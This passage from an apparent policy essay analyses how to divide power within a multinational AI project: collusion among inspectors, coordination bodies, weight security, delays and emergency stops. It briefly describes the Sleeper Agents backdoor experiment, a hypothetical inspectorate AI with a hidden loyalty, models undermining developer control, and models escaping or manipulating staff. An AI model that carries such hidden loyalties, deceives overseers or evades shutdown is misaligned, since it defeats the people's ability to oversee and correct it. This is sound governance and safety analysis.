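Organisations that answer to different authorities could still be bribed, whether with money or something less obvious, such as the promise of a job. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models this danger formally. In models of this kind, a regulator who discovers something a company wants to hide can offer to keep quiet for a price. The government can reward honest reports, but the reward has to be worth at least as much as the bribe. Dividing the work leaves each regulator knowing less, which can reduce the bribe and therefore the reward the government needs to offer.

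As a simplified example, suppose a developer has broken one rule about training and another about internal use. The fine is $100 million for one breach and $130 million for both. A single inspector who found both could demand up to $130 million to stay silent.

Now suppose each of two inspectors finds one breach and does not know what the other has found. An inspector's silence saves the developer $100 million if the other has found nothing, but only $30 million if the other is going to report a breach. An inspector who wants to be sure the developer will pay can therefore demand at most $30 million for staying silent. Rewarding each inspector with slightly more than that would keep both honest, for a total of about $60 million instead of $130 million.

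Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making such "safe" offers, which the company would accept whatever its circumstances. In the example, an inspector who thought there was an even chance that the other inspector had found nothing could demand $100 million and expect $50 million on average, so the smaller reward would be too low. Inspectors have good reason to make safe offers if the developer could refuse and then expose them, which might send them to prison.

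The example also assumes that the inspectors do not bargain together. If they did, the developer could pay each of them $40 million. It would spend $80 million to save $130 million, and both inspectors would earn more than the reward for honesty. Finally, someone above the inspectors must want honest reports and be able to pay for them.

These assumptions are much less plausible for a few powerful states. Governments share intelligence and can negotiate as a group. They can repay each other years later with trade or defence deals that no inspector would connect to the original favour. A government does not face prison if its offer to collude is refused, so it can take more risks in making one. No authority above the states could reward them for honesty, and no realistic reward would match a share in a decisive strategic advantage.

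The model is more useful for managing individual inspectors. An inspectorate could assign people from different countries to different parts of the developer's work, rotate them, and ban them from working for the developer afterwards. But inspectors who each see only one part might miss a plan that would be obvious from all the parts together. They could work separately and send their findings to a central office at the same time, though that office would then know more than anyone else.

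### The pull towards a coordinator

A central office is also tempting because it would simplify coordination. If each of the eight tasks that Ho and colleagues listed had its own organisation, 28 pairs of organisations might need to work together. A coordinator would need only eight links, one to each organisation.

*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, predicts that AI governance will involve many institutions with different members and none in charge of the rest. It warns that without a "conductor" their work could overlap, conflict or leave gaps. Countries could also take each dispute to whichever institution suited them. To reduce these problems, it recommends that countries agree on shared principles from the start.

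The political scientist Ernst Haas thought this kind of problem could lead countries to create more joint authority. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries agreed to create in 1951. A common market in coal and steel worked badly if railways charged extra when freight crossed a border, so the community had to deal with transport too. Haas called this spillover. Businesses, unions and officials who benefited from one step often pressed for the next, and increasingly looked to the joint institutions instead of their own governments.

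By 1958 the same six European countries belonged to three communities, for coal and steel, nuclear energy and the wider economy, each with its own executive. In 1967 the countries merged the three executives into a single Commission. This is a worrying precedent for a joint AI project whose three organisations all have the same members.

An earlier theorist, David Mitrany, proposed in *A Working Peace System* (1943) a separate international agency for each practical task, with whatever members and powers the task required. The agencies could coordinate when they needed to, without a general government above them. Global organisations have mostly developed this way. For example, the agencies for aviation, health and post belong to the UN system but remain separate. Haas himself wrote in 1975 that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete.

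Governments can therefore resist the tendency toward spillover. Giving the bodies different memberships would help, because a merger would need the consent of more governments. But AI development, deployment and enforcement are much more closely connected than aviation and post, because they involve the same chips and models. An emergency could also make a single commander look essential.

The organisations could reduce the need for a central coordinator by agreeing on procedures in advance. For example, the inspectorate might have to send each finding to all the other organisations at once, and the adjudicator might have ten days to rule before the developer's operating licence lapsed. A small secretariat could pass on messages and call meetings but have no power to give orders. Members would still need to watch for any gradual expansion of its role.

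In *Organizational Progeny* (2014), the political scientist Tana Johnson found that officials from existing international organisations often help to design new ones and tend to protect them from government control. An AI inspectorate could therefore be more independent of governments if officials from, say, the IAEA helped to draft its rules. But if the developer came first and its staff designed the inspectorate, they would have an interest in making it depend on their own organisation. Governments could avoid this by creating both at the same time, with separate drafting teams.

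### One AI model behind every organisation

Even organisations with different members and budgets would lose much of their independence if they all used the developer's AI to read reports, check code and draft decisions. One danger is a hidden loyalty, where someone has trained the AI to secretly serve a particular person or government but otherwise behave normally.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers planted it, the experiment is evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, but it gives little indication of how common such behaviour is. An inspectorate's AI with a hidden loyalty might report every violation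 except those by one government.

Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. If three organisations use unrelated models that each have a 5 per cent chance of missing a takeover attempt, the chance that all three miss it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they use the same model in the same way, that chance could be as high as one in 20. Using models from different companies would only partly solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that in one large set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

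A joint project with a monopoly would make it even harder to find an independent model. The inspectorate could keep models that several companies had built before the project began, but these would gradually fall behind the ones they had to check. People could also recheck some of the AI's work. If 1 per cent of its reports were biased, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one biased report, though the checkers would still have to recognise it. Sampling would not reveal a loyalty that affected the AI's behaviour only during a takeover.

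### AI that follows a treaty

Under Forethought's plan, the board could forbid the project's AI from being loyal to one country or person. That rule wouldn't settle what the AI should do when a legitimate organisation gives it an improper order. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that states could handle this by designing their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to follow instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty.

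A treaty might allow the deployment body to cut off a country's access to a model only after the adjudicator has found a violation. If the body told its AI to cut off access, the AI would look for the ruling and refuse if there was none. This could replace some of the protection lost when AI does the work of soldiers and clerks who might have refused an unlawful order.

The paper suggests that such agents could make treaties easier to agree on, because states would need less intrusive monitoring to trust each other to comply. It also identifies serious technical, legal and political obstacles, including how to interpret a treaty. The agents could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the treaty could include its own rules and a body to settle disputes.

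Letting either a tribunal or the AI interpret the treaty could create a new centre of power. If a tribunal decided whether "deployment" included the developer's own research, its ruling would change how every organisation's AI behaved. If the AI interpreted the word instead, a single mistake could affect every organisation. A group of states with enough votes to amend the treaty could also change what the AI was willing to do. To prevent this, the organisations could require several governments to sign any change to the version of the treaty that their AI follows.

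The members would also need to check that each organisation was running a treaty-following model. A government with a copy of the weights could retrain the model to ignore the treaty, so this method works best alongside technical measures that stop any one member from getting a complete copy.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them, which gives some evidence about how independent inspectors behave. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access", comparing them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

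The nonprofit METR had already shown it was willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report that put the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research at "very low". METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

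In October Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

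These redactions mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping other AI developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore knew important evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves.

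METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every three months. At the doubled pace METR estimated, a three-month report would cover about as much progress as Anthropic previously made in six months.

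OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The assessors have different tasks and terms:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
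- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
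- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

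Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An inspectorate for a joint project could not accept this restriction, because a developer trying to take control would probably use an unreleased model. But Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A joint project could send unredacted reports to every member government and publish a version that omits technical secrets.

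Funding also makes it hard for evaluators to stay independent. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though Anthropic and OpenAI supply computing power. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

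Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small to check Anthropic and has close social ties to AI companies. Social ties can weaken an inspector even when the company doesn't pay it, much as a promotional attitude toward nuclear power persisted among regulators who came from the Atomic Energy Commission. METR has criticized Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it.

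Gyges' other objection, that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, is harder to answer. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides whether to act on it. A treaty could give a joint project's inspectors a permanent right of access and require their signature for a training run to continue.

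## What division costs in security and speed

If inspectors must sign off on a training run, they can delay it, and their access gives spies another way in. Dividing a project therefore tends to slow it and can make it less secure. But some ways of dividing a model make it much harder to steal.

### Copies, shares and running models

Suppose a joint project has nine sites, one for each member, and a thief has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each site in a given year. If every site holds a full copy of the weights, the chance that the thief steals at least one copy that year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if one site held the only copy.

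If the sites instead hold shares of the key under a 6-of-9 rule, the thief has to break into at least six of them. The formula used earlier for votes gives a probability of 84 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95³ for exactly six break-ins, and about one in a million for six or more.

That figure applies only while nobody is using the model. If two sites decrypt the weights to run it, a thief can ignore the shares and needs to breach only one of those sites. The risk is then 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. Computing on the shares would avoid decryption, but is still far too slow for a frontier model. Unless protected chips or a split model can hide the weights, the number of sites that run the model affects the risk of theft much more than the number that hold shares.

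The calculation also assumes that break-ins at different sites are independent, which is often false. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a single flaw opens all nine sites, the risk to the shares is at least 1 per cent, nearly 9,000 times the original figure.

A realistic worry is that nine sites could all be compromised at once if they installed the same poisoned software. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked specialists how feasible 44 ways of stealing AI research secrets would be for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. Attacks through software suppliers scored highly for every kind of attacker. The study's strictest level of protection includes separate supply chains for different parts of a project, which would be hard to arrange for frontier AI chips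 because very few companies make them.

Thieves can also pick the weakest target. If one of the nine sites had a 20 per cent risk and the others 5 per cent, the chance of losing at least one full copy would rise to 47 per cent. If the sites held key shares instead, the risk would rise only to about three in a million, because a thief who breached the weak site would still need shares from five others.

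Sending copies between sites could also make theft harder to detect. An earlier RAND report (2024) notes that frontier weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. But if a project regularly sent new versions to nine sites, a theft might look like an ordinary delivery.

Splitting the weights does not protect the methods used to create them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that these methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some are simple enough to explain in a half-hour call. The specialists worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or in casual conversation. A project with nine governments would probably have more people who could leak the methods this way.

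The strictest protection for such secrets would require researchers to work only in isolated, hardened buildings, with limits on travel and perhaps living quarters on site. It would also bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which would make independent inspection much harder.

### The case for concentration

An international project would involve more actors, which MacAskill says could make its secrets harder to protect. He also expects it to have more bureaucracy than a project run by the United States alone, in Forethought's comparison of the two. The added bureaucracy could make the project fall behind its competitors, or manage safety so badly that it lost control of its AI.

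*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development, but identifies one advantage of doing so: a single project could set one list of danger signs that would halt its work, without the risk that a less careful American competitor would ignore them. Competition can weaken such commitments. For instance, an October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

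This is a good argument for having one developer, but a project that divides power among its members could also have one developer and one list of danger signs. The argument counts against dividing power only if the members would take too long to agree that a danger sign had appeared.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be harder to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that some weaknesses increase with the number of projects, since each has its own security systems, while others depend on the total number of people and buildings. A very large project could have more weaknesses than several smaller ones combined. It would also be a more attractive target, and spies might attack before its defences were ready. The same reasoning applies to a project's sites, so 5 per cent may be too low for a site that holds the only copy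 of the weights.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise for a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member states, to bring enough leading researchers together. Members could spread some training across countries, though performance would be slightly better with the chips in one place. Governments would oversee the partnership but let its leaders make operational decisions quickly. In the earlier example, having three core sites instead of nine would reduce the chance of losing a full copy from 37 to 14 per cent.

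### How much delay a lead can pay for

A project well ahead of its rivals can move slowly without being overtaken. The very large training runs in Forethought's plan are partly meant to provide such a lead. MacAskill would accept AGI arriving earlier in exchange for more control over its development.

Suppose 20 decisions a year hold up the work for two weeks each, a total of 40 weeks. If the project starts a year ahead of a rival that keeps working at full speed, it will end the year 12 weeks ahead. If it starts only 13 weeks ahead, it will end the year 27 weeks behind.

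Delays would matter more in an intelligence explosion. If research ran ten times as fast, each week of waiting would lose as much progress as ten weeks at the old pace. Reviewing the work would also take longer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* estimates that if AI made development 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to oversee it. The paper therefore recommends a firm limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research.

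A project with a small lead would face pressure to abandon its procedures. Members might let the developer or the host government approve training runs alone until the emergency was over, which would remove the division of power when they needed it most. If they refused, a less careful rival might build AGI first.

They could withhold chips to slow the rival, but this would probably help only for a time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) concludes that export controls can gain time but may not contain AI permanently. A verified agreement for both sides to slow down would be more useful, if the rival would accept one.

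The members also cannot assume that pooling their resources will give them a large lead. Forethought warns that China might respond to a centralised western project by centralising its own work. Governments that had justified their project as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even if they were far ahead. A partnership without the United States would probably start behind. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

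### Which decisions can wait

The members can take weeks to decide whether to start a risky training run or release a model's weights, because a wrong decision could be impossible to reverse, while waiting only delays the run or release. But they might have only minutes to stop a model that has begun to break into other computers.

Collecting many signatures that quickly is difficult, especially from founders in time zones from North America to New Zealand. If each of the nine has a 50 per cent chance of answering an urgent request within an hour, the chance that at least one answers in time is 99.8 per cent, but the chance that at least six do is only 25 per cent.

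A common remedy is to make it easy to stop work and hard to start it. Under the rules in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it could not manipulate them into letting the run continue. The person who raised the alarm might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and a credible alarm would reach the project's board within several more hours. Factories already use similar rules. For example, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it if they suspect a safety or quality problem.

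The board would vote on whether to proceed before training began, after its first stage, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model received access to any new system. Each time, the developers would have to present evidence that it was safe to go on, and a supermajority would have to agree.

The project would also need a fast way to pass on warnings. In 1959, the US government created a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, the time such messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The joint project's system would have to link nine governments, some of which might not want to reveal how they had learned of a danger.

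Security measures can delay a shutdown. The same proposal would disconnect the data centres from outside networks, which would prevent anyone from shutting them down remotely. The president would have to send the order through someone inside the project. In a joint project, that person might work for the government that had just seized the building. Expiring licences would be more reliable, but they could take a day or longer to run out.

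Repairing a security flaw is urgent too, but letting one member install new software is riskier than letting it stop a run, because a supposed repair could contain a backdoor. The project could shut down the affected machines until six members had approved the repair. A shutdown would be reasonable for a training run, but not for a model that hospitals were using.

Any three members might be allowed to approve an emergency repair to a model in use, but the repair would expire after three days unless six members confirmed it. MIRI's draft agreement has a similar rule for emergency changes to training limits. The members could still act too late, because a malicious update might leak the weights within minutes.

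### When stopping is too easy

Making a run easy to stop would lead to false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people can halt a run and each does so by mistake once every ten years, causing 100 false alarms a year. If senior staff resolve each one within an hour, the project loses about 100 hours, just over 1 per cent of the year. If each alarm instead goes to nine governments that take three days to respond, the project loses 300 days.

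Leaving the chips idle would also be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading AI computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028. If its chips are useful for four years, each idle day will waste about $14 million. That is very little compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but a project with a small lead might care more about the lost time.

Some alarms might be deliberate sabotage. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers allowing staff only to request a pause, with another team quickly reviewing the request. But if a model could escape within minutes, even a quick review might take too long. The most cautious rule would let staff stop the run immediately and require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

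The rules for restarting create a larger problem, because the proposal would require a supermajority of the board to resume training after a pause. In a joint project with a 6-of-9 rule, any four governments could refuse to restart a run after a single false alarm. Without the alarm, they might have had no power to interrupt a run that the members had already approved. Making training easy to stop would therefore give them another chance to block the project until their demands are met, and a rival could bribe or threaten them to block it.

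One solution is to make stops expire. For example, one employee could stop a run for an hour, one government for a day and three governments for a week, but only a majority could stop it for longer. Each government would also need a limit on how often it could use its day, because otherwise several could take turns to keep the run stopped. These rules would make blackmail much less useful, but they would also let a majority resume a dangerous run if the minority could not prove the danger in time.

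### Duplication, gaps and forum shopping

Separate organisations would have drawbacks even without an emergency. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central institution with several smaller ones, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Each smaller institution has to hire its own AI experts, who are scarce. Governments have to attend more meetings and write more reports, which is hardest for poorer countries.

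In a joint AI project, some of this duplication would be worthwhile because it would help keep the inspectorate independent. But the three organisations could safely share routine administration such as payroll, since duplicating it would protect nobody.

Institutions with different aims can also undermine each other. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the switch became a serious problem for climate agreements, and countries took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Similarly, an AI deployment body might send model weights to more countries to share the benefits fairly, which would make the inspectorate's work much harder.

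Other problems may fall outside every institution's remit. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues found that international law did not clearly cover problems including AI-enabled cyberwarfare. In a joint project, the developer's internal use of its models could also go uncovered.

Having several institutions also lets countries forum shop, or choose the institution most likely to take their side. Developed countries moved negotiations on intellectual property in trade away from a UN trade body, first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing countries. Powerful countries are usually the most successful at this. If the United States disliked an inspectorate's ruling on internal use, it might ask a friendlier deployment body to declare the same activity acceptable. The treaty could prevent this by giving one adjudicator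 the final say on where each organisation's powers end.

Forum shopping can also get around a deadlock. When talks on banning anti-personnel landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved to another and produced the Ottawa Treaty. If the single board of a joint project deadlocked, there would be no second forum to turn to.

One disadvantage of a central institution is that it can take a long time to create, especially with many members. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In a round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. Nine founders might therefore agree fairly quickly, but Cihon and colleagues expect talks on a new technology to be harder when a few countries have much more at stake, as they do in AI.

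A central institution may also be easier for a company or government to capture, because there is only one organisation to influence. If it fails, all its functions may fail at once, whereas a system of several institutions fails completely only if all of them do.

This advantage would not fully apply to division by function. If three organisations can all inspect data centres, two can continue when one fails, but if only one can inspect them, its failure leaves the project without inspections. Designers could give a second organisation some capacity to inspect, but this would mean more duplication.

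Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of institutional design matter more than the choice between one institution and many, and that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They were writing about AI governance in general, before most designs for a joint developer were proposed, so their cases are better evidence about administrative burdens than about the risk of a takeover.

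### The designs compared

The following table rates six designs for a project with nine members. "Good" means a low risk of theft, little delay, little deadlock or strong resistance to a takeover. The ratings are rough judgements, because nobody has used any of the divided designs for frontier AI. The ratings for protected chips assume mature hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Aarne and Petrie stress that governments would first have to trust the hardware.

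| Design | Theft by outsiders | Delay | Deadlock | Resistance to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation at one site | Fair: there is only one site to guard, but it is a very tempting target | Good: one management can decide within hours | Good: nobody else has to agree | Poor: whoever controls the site has the weights and the chips |
| Separate organisations for development, deployment and enforcement | Fair: there can still be one site, but more people need access | Fair: major decisions wait for other organisations | Fair: organisations can block each other or dispute their powers | Fair: others can refuse to cooperate, but the developer can still run its model |
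| A full copy of the weights in every member state | Poor: one successful theft is enough | Good: each member can use its copy without asking | Good: no member can stop the others from using their copies | Fair: no member has a monopoly, but each can misuse the model alone |
| Stored weights with a 6-of-9 key | Good: a thief needs six shares, as long as nobody has decrypted the model | Fair: six members must agree before anyone can use it | Fair: any four members can refuse | Fair: the key protects a stored model but not a running one |
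| One part of the model in each member state | Good: a thief needs every part or has to retrain the missing ones | Poor: answers have to pass through nine countries | Poor: any member can stop the model | Good if the chips are spread evenly; fair if one member has half |
| Protected chips that need licences from six members | Fair: the chips hide the weights, but opening one could reveal a finished model | Fair: members have to keep approving jobs and renewing licences | Fair: any four members can withhold a licence | Fair: a host would struggle to unlock enough chips for a large training run, but might extract a finished model |
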